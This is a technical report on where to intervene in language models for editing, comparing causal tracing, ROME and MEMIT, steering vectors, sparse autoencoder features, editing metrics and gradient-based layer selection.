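# Choosing where to edit a language model: localisation for editing, steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features

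## Layers, directions and features as places to intervene

Model editing means changing one fact or behaviour of a trained language model while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It takes less computation than retraining, but the editor must decide where in the model to make the change. Localisation means identifying which parts of a model (layers, attention heads, neurons, directions, features) are responsible for a behaviour or suited to changing it. Methods that judge a part by how well an intervention there works have no common name in the literature, so this report uses the descriptive label "editing-aware localisation".

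*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the Space Needle's location in Seattle as its running example. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, continues with "Seattle". Someone who wanted it to continue with "Paris" could rewrite a weight matrix in one of the model's MLP layers, alter the output of an attention head, or add a vector to the activations that pass between layers. They could also use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find a feature in those activations and then strengthen it. A change to the weights is permanent, while a change to activations lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it while the model runs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such work, describes all of these objects in one notation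 and treats finding an object and acting on it as separate stages.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, and each block adds its output to that vector. Leaving out normalisation, the state at a given token after layer l is

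h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. They also point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that connect to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Single coordinates of the stream therefore have no special standing, and the natural thing to act on is a direction.

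An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own result to the stream. Heads are the only components that can move information from one token position to another. The model needs them in the Space Needle example because the name comes early in the sentence and the prediction comes at the end.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also "feed-forward layer") processes each token position separately, using two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function f between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating the rows of the first matrix as keys and the rows of the second as values:

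MLP(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches key i, and the layer outputs the sum of the values weighted by these matches. To find out what activates the keys, Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The patterns in lower layers were mostly in wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while those in higher layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

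The evidence about values is weaker. In layers 1 to 10, the next word that each value favours almost never matched the word that followed its key's top passage. In higher layers the match rate rose to about 3.5%, which is far above chance but still small. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single memory in it. A fact such as the Space Needle's city is therefore unlikely to be found in one key-value pair.

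### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues test which internal states carry a fact by corrupting the model's input and then restoring its internal states one at a time. The procedure takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter stores every state at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in general. The probability of "Seattle" drops.
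3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but at one token i and one layer l the experimenter puts the stored clean state back and lets the later layers carry on from there.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(Seattle | clean) − P(Seattle | noise)

indirect effect of (i, l) = P(Seattle | noise, clean state restored at i, l) − P(Seattle | noise)

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show a trace of a Space Needle prompt in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They divide the indirect effect by the total effect, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. A state that brought the probability back to 0.5 in that trace would score about 0.54.

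Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, noise cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring states at the last token of the prompt, just before the output, also had a strong effect, as one would expect. At the last subject token, restoring only MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6. From this, Meng and colleagues inferred that middle MLP layers look up properties of the subject when they process its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

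A further experiment by Meng and colleagues supports the role of the MLPs. They froze the MLP outputs at the subject token at their corrupted values, then restored the hidden states again. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, because that effect depends on the MLPs above them, but restoring states in higher layers still did. Freezing attention did not produce this difference between layers.

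This localisation is coarse, though. Restoring one MLP output alone did almost nothing, so the 6.6-point figure comes from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, a fifth of the network's depth. The figure is also an average, and individual cases vary. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the token that mattered was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" had little effect.

### ROME and MEMIT

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from the same paper, changes the second weight matrix of a single middle MLP layer. It is a locate-then-edit method, which means it first finds a site and then changes the weights there. The terms "key" and "value" also appear in ROME, but with different meanings. A key in ROME is the whole vector of activations that enters the second matrix, whereas Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key.

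To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first runs the model on the landmark's name after some fifty short random texts. It averages the vectors that enter the matrix it will edit at the name's last token, and uses this average as the key. It then searches, by gradient descent, for an output vector that would make the model predict "Paris" if the MLP layer produced it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit changes the landmark's location but not what kind of thing it is. Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that the key produces exactly the new output, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. This rank-one edit adds one fixed direction to the matrix's output, in proportion to how well the input matches the key. It does not change the reverse association, so "The iconic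 landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit.

ROME edits one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands at once. Causal tracing on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, pointed to MLP layers 3 to 8, and MEMIT edits all of them. For each fact, it finds a vector that produces the new answer when added to the residual stream at layer 8 on the subject's last token. It then works upwards from layer 3, changing each MLP matrix to supply a roughly equal share of that vector. It recomputes the activations after every layer because each change alters the input to the next. MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new associations and allows small errors in any of them, whereas ROME requires an exact match for its one key.

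### Steering vectors

A steering vector leaves the weights alone. It is a vector that one adds to the activations while the model runs, to push the output towards or away from some behaviour. The commonest recipe subtracts averages. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy or refusal and appended to each question either the answer that shows the behaviour or the answer that shows its opposite. With N such pairs, the vector for layer l is

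v = (1/N) Σ [ h(l) with the positive answer − h(l) with the negative answer ]

where h is the residual stream at the answer letter. Since the two prompts in a pair share everything except that letter, most of what is irrelevant cancels. When the model generates text, they add αv to the stream at layer l, at every token after the user's prompt. The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

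*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares the common variants of steering vectors. Activation Addition uses only a single pair of prompts, while Inference-Time Intervention shifts the outputs of attention heads rather than the full residual stream. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the token position where the vector is extracted and the position where it is injected. Choosing where to steer therefore means choosing a layer and a set of token positions as well as a direction.

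Panickssery and colleagues chose which layer to steer by testing every layer. Steering had the largest effect at layer 13 and its neighbours in Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. They also looked at where behaviours first become visible in the activations. In the smaller model, the activations for examples with and without refusal separated quite suddenly at layer 10, a few layers before steering had its greatest effect.

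How well steering worked depended on the behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector at layer 13 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer, the one that accepts correction, from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Even adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. The layer search and the evaluation used the same 50 held-out questions per behaviour, so the results at the best layer may be overstated. Larger multipliers made the generated text worse.

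A steering vector does not depend on the subject of the prompt. One that pushes the model towards "Paris" would push just as hard when the prompt is about the Golden Gate Bridge, unless someone restricts when to apply it.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Neurons make awkward sites because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues give the usual explanation, superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them directions that are nearly, but not quite, at right angles. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. In the form set out by *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), with the usual linear decoder, it takes an activation h and computes

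z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers z, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from it. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping z sparse, so that only a few entries differ from zero for any given input. A standard way to enforce this is an L1 penalty, which gives a loss of the form

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

Each entry j is a feature. Its activation zⱼ measures how strongly the feature is present, and the feature adds zⱼ times column j of W_dec, its decoder direction, to the rebuilt activation. One can intervene on a feature by clamping it, which means holding zⱼ at a chosen value while the model runs.

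The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no term for interpretability, so researchers have to check after training whether a feature is interpretable. *Position* (2025) reserves the phrase "interpretable feature" for one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) listed editing among the uses that SAEs could make easier, and there are now many more features to choose from. Google has released SAEs for all layers and sub-layers of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). It is less certain whether SAE features are much easier to interpret than the model's own units. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that the difference is small.

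### Measuring an edit

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Seattle may still answer "Paris" when the prompt is reworded, or may now place every landmark in Seattle. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test for both failures. Each of its 21,919 records contains a true fact, a false replacement to which the unedited model usually assigns a low probability, a prompt to edit, two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts. The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects for which the original answer is correct, such as the Louvre, which should stay in Paris. Meng and colleagues used these prompts rather than random facts because similar subjects have similar internal representations, so an edit is most likely to damage facts about them.

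Three scores follow. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the true one on the original prompt. The paraphrase score is the same share on the rewordings, and measures generalisation. The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the true answer is still the more probable one, and measures specificity, which many papers call locality. Single edits to GPT-2 XL gave these percentages:

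| Editing method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

As the first row shows, the unedited model rates the false answer as more likely on about a fifth of the neighbourhood prompts, so ROME's 75.4 is close to the highest score an edit could be expected to reach. Plain fine-tuning also produces the new answer for subjects the edit should not affect. Capped fine-tuning mostly avoids this, but the edit often fails when the prompt is reworded.

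Any single score can mislead. When the MEMIT paper tested 10,000 simultaneous edits on GPT-J, an older editor called MEND had the best neighbourhood score of the methods compared, 83.0, because it had left the model nearly unchanged. Its efficacy score was only 15.7. ROME fell to about 50 on efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood, while MEMIT scored 98.9, 88.6 and 73.7 respectively.

Efficacy in this sense records only which of two answers is ahead. Hase and colleagues use a graded version, the rewrite score, which is the gain in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible gain:

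rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90, the rewrite score is about 0.90. The paraphrase score uses the same calculation. The neighbourhood score is scaled so that 1 means the new answer's probability on neighbouring prompts did not change.

Specificity is the measure in most doubt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, sampled 2,000 specificity questions from zsRE, another common editing dataset, and asked them of an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset's, so most of the questions test whether an edited model has kept knowledge it didn't show before the edit. CounterFact's method of comparing two candidate answers tends to be too lenient, because an edit can considerably change the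 model's output on a neighbouring prompt and still pass if the old answer remains more likely than the new one. Liu and colleagues propose dropping reference answers and comparing the model's output distribution before and after the edit. This seems a better definition, since specificity concerns what the edit changed. However, most published results on choosing a site rely on the older scores.

### Two questions in one word

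Causal tracing measures how much of the old answer ("Seattle") a state can bring back in a damaged run, which bears on where the model computes the fact. It doesn't involve the new answer ("Paris"). The editing scores measure how well an edit produces the new answer and what else it changes, which bears on where to intervene. Both questions are called localisation and are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues, for instance, define the "decisive layer" as the one where an intervention best steers the model towards the edit target, but give causal tracing as the way to find it.

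Meng and colleagues checked whether edits work best where tracing effects are strongest. They applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the last subject token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to where tracing effects peak. This agreement is between averages over many facts. When Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact, tracing results did not predict which edits would succeed.

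Editing-aware localisation addresses the second question directly. Its simplest form is the layer sweep of Panickssery and colleagues, in which they intervened at every candidate site, measured the effect and kept the best. This is practical for a few dozen layers, but an SAE dictionary has far too many features to test every combination. The best site also depends on the kind of intervention. When Meng and colleagues tuned their baselines on 50 CounterFact records, plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL worked best at layer 1, far from ROME's best layers. In GPT-J, they chose layer 21 for plain fine-tuning and layer 0 for the capped version, while ROME's default is layer 6. With so few records, the exact layers may not hold up, but they span most of GPT-J's 28 layers.

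## Why causal tracing does not show which layer to edit

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, based on tracing effects averaged over many facts. But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts individually in GPT-J, they found many whose effects peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. ROME still worked on these facts at layer 6, where its average rewrite score over all 652 facts was 99%. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing with editing one fact at a time, and much of the later work on where to edit builds on their result.

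### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the roughly one third of those facts that GPT-J completes correctly, since a fact the model has not learned has no location to find. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five neighbouring layers and recorded the largest effect at any token as each layer's tracing effect. They then applied ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28 (the final layer). The nine layers and 652 facts give 5,868 pairs of a tracing effect and a rewrite score.

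If edits work better at the layer where the model stores a fact, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should have higher rewrite scores there. The correlation was −0.13, so they had slightly lower scores. Tracing effects account for less than 2% of the variation in rewrite scores at that layer (r² = 0.017). The negative correlation is statistically significant, but it doesn't hold at most other layers, where the correlation was close to zero.

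Hase and colleagues also pooled the data from all nine layers and fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. A regression's R² is the share of the variance in the score that its predictors account for.

| Predictors of ROME's rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Edit layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edit layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

The first regression predicts the average score for whichever layer ROME edited, regardless of the fact being edited. The second fits one straight line to the tracing effects. The third fits a separate line for each layer and improves on the first by only 0.1 percentage points. Some of those lines may slope downwards, so even a larger gain would not by itself show that edits work better where tracing effects are strong.

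### Making the edit more like the trace

Causal tracing raises the probability of the true answer on a prompt with a noised subject, while ROME raises the probability of a false answer on a clean prompt. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the true answer is "Spain" and the false answer is "Sweden". They call the standard edit "error injection" and designed four variants that resemble tracing more closely.

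- Tracing reversal trains the model to give, on the clean prompt, the answer it gives when the subject is noised.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Spain", which is often well below 1 even when the model answers correctly.
- Fact forcing raises the probability of "Spain" on the prompt with the noised subject. It has little practical use, but its input, target and objective all match those of tracing.

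They tried each variant with ROME, with MEMIT on five layers, and with capped fine-tuning of one layer or five. The five-layer versions can change exactly the layers whose outputs the trace restores. For two of these methods, the edit layer and the tracing effect predicted the rewrite score as follows:

| Editing problem | ROME: R² from layer | ROME: added by tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: R² from layer | Fine-tuning five layers: added by tracing |
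|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 94.7% | 0.1 | 77.5% | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4% | 1.5 | 75.1% | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | 85.7% | 0.0 | 69.8% | 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0% | 0.0 | 42.4% | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2% | 0.3 | 63.4% | 3.2 |

The 3.2-point gain for fact forcing is the largest for any combination of problem and method. Fine-tuning a single layer gave 2.7 points, and MEMIT gave 0.9. Hase and colleagues attribute the relationship to the noised input by elimination, since changing the target or lowering a probability instead of raising it made little difference among the variants with a clean prompt.

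Hase and colleagues conclude only that there must be deeper reasons why a problem built to match tracing gains so little. One likely reason is that tracing and fine-tuning work differently even when their inputs and goals are the same. Tracing puts back the activations that the model computed on the clean prompt, so it can only recover what a layer already contributed. Fine-tuning searches for any weight change that produces "Spain", even one unlike anything the layer did before, so a layer may be easy to train even if restoring its activations has no effect.

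### How much variation there was to predict

The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 in rewrite scores over all edits. If eight layers scored 0.98 and the ninth scored zero, the standard deviation would be 0.98 × √(1/9 × 8/9), or about 0.31. Nearly all of the variance therefore comes from ROME's failure at layer 28, the last layer. The regression on rewrite score shows that one should not edit that layer, but it gives little guidance on choosing among the other eight.

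The same ceiling affects the correlation at layer 6. Edit success there averages 99%, so it varies very little between facts. Hase and colleagues had tuned their methods on that layer to keep the average from going above 99%. A weak correlation at layer 6 is therefore poor evidence that tracing is uninformative.

However, tracing also adds little on measures where the edit layer leaves more of the variance unexplained. For ROME's paraphrase score, the layer accounts for only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect brings the total to 30.3%. If tracing were a useful guide to individual facts, it should have explained more of the remaining 70% or so. For the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the layer accounts for 62.0% and tracing adds 0.9 points. At most layers, the relationship between this average and the tracing effect is slightly negative.

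Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with zsRE questions, GPT-2 XL, a ten-layer tracing window, and tracing effects taken only at the last subject token. They also tried zeroing in place of tracing. Zeroing sets MLP outputs to zero and measures how much the answer's probability falls, and it didn't predict edit success either. The negative result is therefore fairly robust for short factual prompts and MLP edits in models of up to 6 billion parameters, but they caution against generalising it beyond those conditions.

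### Possible explanations

Diffuse storage, in which the model spreads each fact over so many layers that any edit hits part of it, is not the main reason causal tracing fails to show which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues tested this explanation on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects, for which at most three layers besides the peak reached half of the peak's effect. Even for these facts, tracing added only 0.2 points to the R² for ROME.

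Hase et al. hypothesise that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer could outweigh a fact that the model retrieves earlier or later. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this, and they note that it would be surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

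*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) describes a case that fits the override hypothesis. Its tool shows which words rank highest in the residual stream after each layer. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", words connected with South Africa first reach the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranks first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranks first at layer 24. In this single example, the edited answer emerges much earlier than the original did, which suggests that the edit overrides the stored fact without replacing it. Causal tracing would have selected layer 7 for this prompt, and an edit there gave similar results.

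Benz and colleagues also found that the traced layer depends on wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the trace peaked at layers 16, 12 and 20 in three phrasings. For the Space Needle's location, it peaked at layer 18 in one phrasing and 14 in another. They chose these prompts by hand, and the peaks fell in the same broad region of a 48-layer model. But if a trace shifts this much with phrasing, noise in the tracing measure may partly explain why the correlation in Hase and colleagues' data is weak. Averaging over many facts would cancel most of this noise, so tracing could be more useful for finding a good layer for a whole dataset than for finding the best layer for one fact.

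Another possibility is that training moves the behaviour away from the components that localisation identified before the edit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and repeatedly measured which components mattered for a task. The important attention components shifted considerably, even on tasks the model had mastered, while MLP components stayed relatively stable. This shift may matter for edits to attention, but it explains little about the GPT-J experiments, which changed only MLP layers. An edit might also act on a different subspace of a layer's activations from the one that carries the fact.

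Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the MLP layers and the last subject token, but they treat where a model carries a fact and where to edit the model as separate questions.

### Average effects in masked diffusion models

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing effects with editing success using layer averages. A masked diffusion model starts from a block of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the context on both sides, whereas GPT-style models predict one token after another. Park and Jo studied LLaDA, which its developers trained from scratch, and Dream, which started from the weights of the GPT-style model Qwen2.5. They moved a four-layer MEMIT edit through each model one layer at a time, always at the last subject token, and measured how often the edit succeeded. They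 then ranked the layer positions by editing success and by average tracing effect.

The rank correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. The choice of localisation method does not explain the difference, since a gradient-based method and removing MLP outputs both agreed closely with tracing in each model (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98). In Dream, tracing effects decline after the early-to-middle layers, but edits work well over a much broader range. Tracing therefore identified layers where edits work, but did not show that many other layers would do as well. When most positions score about equally, a rank correlation depends on small differences between them, much as it does for ROME's rewrite scores in GPT-J.

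The figure for LLaDA also needs some care, because neighbouring four-layer windows share three layers, so their scores are far from independent, and any two smooth curves that rise and fall together will have a high rank correlation. Park and Jo traced and edited different sets of facts, so they could not compare tracing and editing results for the same fact. Their result is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues, because tracing scores can rise and fall with the average success of edits across layers and still not predict which layer to edit for a given fact.

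Park and Jo chose layers by measuring the results of edits directly. The best window was layers 4 to 7 in both diffusion models but layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5, even though Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights. They also found that in DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model adapted from GPT-2, the tracing effect was strongest at the first subject token, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last subject token and only 62% at the first.

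### What a layer chosen by tracing costs

Even a layer that is good on average may be well short of the best one. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, who propose selecting layers by gradients, compared the layer chosen by tracing with the best single layer for a whole dataset. They used R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, and measured rewrite accuracy:

| Model and dataset | Layer chosen by tracing | Best single layer |
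|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 0.942 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 0.689 | 0.826 |
| Gemma 3 12B, WikiBio | 0.682 | 0.854 |

Datta and colleagues identified the best single layer on the test data, which gives it a small advantage here. The gaps on WikiBio, a dataset with long queries, are too large for this advantage alone to explain. Choosing the best layer separately for every WikiBio fact would have raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy only from 0.826 to 0.890, so most of the improvement over tracing came from finding one good layer for the whole dataset. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the layer matters more than the individual fact's trace.

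Tracing chose better layers than random selection did, but how much performance is lost by relying on it depends on the editor. With EMMET, a method that generalises ROME and MEMIT, the layer chosen by tracing scored 0.826 on WikiBio in GPT-2 XL, although specificity was lower than with R-ROME. Tracing may not save time either, since in some WikiBio runs it took about as long as trying the edit at every layer.

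In other settings the choice of layer makes less difference. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares layers selected by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma 3, using an editor that learns to predict weight changes. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time with the traced layers and 94.8% with the last three. The difference was larger on a finer test of generalisation, 75.0% against 70.9%. *Moir* (2026), another editing method, still uses tracing and edits the six consecutive layers with the largest total tracing effect.

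### When researchers know where a fact is stored

In all of these experiments, the only evidence of where the model stores a fact comes from the localisation method. If the locations it identifies are not the ones where editing works well, the method may just have identified the wrong locations. Two studies of unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge) avoid this problem by first inserting facts into known weights.

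Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, inserted synthetic facts and used a score to find the weights that stored them. The score was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.981 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet the weights that stored a fact were the better place to unlearn it for only 17 of 36 facts. Updating a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable addition to the weights, worked better for 35 of the 36. As with layers in GPT-J, one site was better almost regardless of where the fact was stored. Inaccurate localisation cannot explain this mismatch between where facts were stored and where unlearning worked better.

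Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) provide contrary evidence in *LACUNA*. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Training on each group could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then compared existing unlearning methods with OracleGrad, a simple method that they gave the locations of those weights. In the smaller model, SimNPO, the strongest existing method, removed email addresses almost as well as OracleGrad. But its changes were barely more likely to fall on the right weights than on others, with an AUROC of 0.515 against 0.915 for OracleGrad.

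The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the addresses by fine-tuning the models on other people's details and prompting them repeatedly for the forgotten ones. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO generally did equally well on phone and driver's licence numbers. A method can suppress an answer without removing the stored information, and a rewrite score measured straight after an edit would not reveal this. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes a related reason to edit the layers that look up a fact rather than those that later extract the answer. If the knowledge stays in the residual stream, someone may find another way to extract it.

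Location may therefore matter more for whether a change lasts than for whether it works at first. The evidence is limited because OracleGrad and SimNPO also use different training objectives, which may explain some of the difference. Ordinary pretraining also doesn't confine a fact to a fixed set of weights, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories may not be very localised in most models.

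## Scoring layers and heads by expected editing success

The most direct way to choose a layer is to try editing at each one and keep the best. Datta and colleagues did this with R-ROME on a proxy set, a random tenth of each dataset (about 100 facts for zsRE and 30 for WikiBio). For the remaining facts, they used the layer with the highest average rewrite accuracy, which is the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly.

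The layer that scores best on the proxy set is often not the best on the test set, but it usually scores almost as well there. For CounterFact in Gemma 3 12B, layer 8 was best on the proxy set and layer 35 on the test set, but they scored 0.994 and 1.000 on the test facts. The largest gap among the fifteen combinations of model and dataset was for zsRE in Gemma, where the layer chosen on the proxy set scored 0.933 and the best layer scored 0.976. As with ROME in GPT-J, many layers work about equally well.

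A proxy set from a different dataset usually works too. The average gap in rewrite accuracy was only about 0.02, but a few choices were poor. When Datta and colleagues used CounterFact to choose Gemma's layer and then edited WikiBio facts, accuracy was 0.681, compared with 0.852 when they used WikiBio to choose the layer. Short facts seem to be unreliable for choosing the layer in which to edit long ones.

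The sweep also needs a score that measures more than specificity. Selecting for specificity alone picks GPT-2 XL's last layer on all five datasets. This is probably because an edit there does almost nothing, since no later attention can carry a change at the subject's token to the end of the prompt.

### One layer for every fact

A sweep over a dataset picks one layer to edit for all facts. To see how much this reduces editing performance, Datta and colleagues also found the best layer for each test fact separately. They call a fixed layer "golden" if its average performance is close to that of using the best layer for each fact.

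The paper's text lists five combinations of model and dataset in which the difference was not statistically significant. Its table shows six out of fifteen, because the text omits Llama 2 7B on CounterFact, where the scores were 0.9995 and 1.0000. The fixed layer was significantly worse in the other nine combinations, but the losses were small. Outside WikiBio, the best fixed layer scored at least 0.94 in every model. The largest gap was on WikiBio in Gemma, 0.854 against 0.930.

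The choice of golden layers varies with the data more than the scores do, although Datta and colleagues describe golden layers as a property of the model and largely independent of the data. The layers chosen using the five proxy sets ranged from 12 to 19 in GPT-2 XL, but from 2 to 18 in Llama 2 and from 8 to 27 in Gemma.

In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, choosing layers for each input also helped little. Compared with using traced layers, it raised edit success by 0.8 percentage points and the finer generalisation score by 1.2, but lowered ordinary generalisation by 2.2.

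### Layer Gradient Analysis

Testing edits for 100 facts at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers takes 4,800 trial edits. Datta and colleagues propose Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA) to estimate the best layer without trial edits. LGA uses gradients of the loss, which is low when the model gives an answer a high probability. The gradient for a layer shows how much the loss would change for a small increase in each of that layer's weights.

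For each fact i in the proxy set and each layer L, LGA computes one gradient for the old answer, gᵢ(L), and one for the new answer, g′ᵢ(L). Both come from the unedited model. The layer's score is the sum of their inner products, and LGA picks the layer with the highest score:

score(L) = Σᵢ gᵢ(L) · g′ᵢ(L)

Suppose a model has three layers with two weights each, and the proxy set contains one fact.

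| Layer | Old-answer gradient | New-answer gradient | Inner product | Length of new-answer gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 8 | 2.83 |
| 3 | (4, −1) | (1, 4) | 0 | 4.12 |

LGA picks layer 2. The gradients at layer 1 point the same way but are small, and those at layer 3 are large but at right angles to each other. With more facts, one would add up the inner products for each layer and then compare the totals.

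Datta and colleagues justify the score by the size of the weight change that an edit needs. Suppose the edit has to lower the new answer's loss by δ. To a first approximation, the smallest change to layer L that does this has length δ / ‖g′(L)‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so ‖g′(L)‖ is at least score(L) / G, where G is the length of the longest old-answer gradient in any layer. It follows that

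smallest change at layer L ≤ δG / score(L)

A high score therefore guarantees that a small change is enough, and a small change should do less damage to other knowledge.

The derivation is correct, but it doesn't justify using the old answer. The exact size of the smallest change depends only on the new-answer gradient, which LGA has already computed. In the example, it is 0.35δ at layer 2 and 0.24δ at layer 3, so LGA rejects layer 3 even though it needs the smaller change.

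Agreement between the gradients is also an odd thing to want in an edit, because if their inner product is positive, a small step that makes "Paris" more likely also makes "Seattle" more likely. One possible explanation is that both answers are cities, so both gradients are large and similar in layers that strongly affect which kind of answer the model gives about this subject. Datta and colleagues offer a different intuition, based on earlier work, that weights with large gradients for a memorised text are good places to unlearn it, and layers with large gradients for a new task are good places to learn it.

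Datta and colleagues discard layers whose scores are statistical outliers before LGA takes the highest remaining score, although their derivation would favour a layer with an extremely high score.

### Comparison with SaLEM, tracing and the sweep

An earlier gradient method, SaLEM (Salient Layers Editing Model), uses only the corrected answer. In *Correcting Language Model Outputs by Editing Salient Layers*, Mishra, Soliman and colleagues (2024) take the absolute gradient of the loss for every weight, average it within each layer and select the layer with the highest average. They then edit that layer with MEND, which trains a small network to turn gradients into weight changes.

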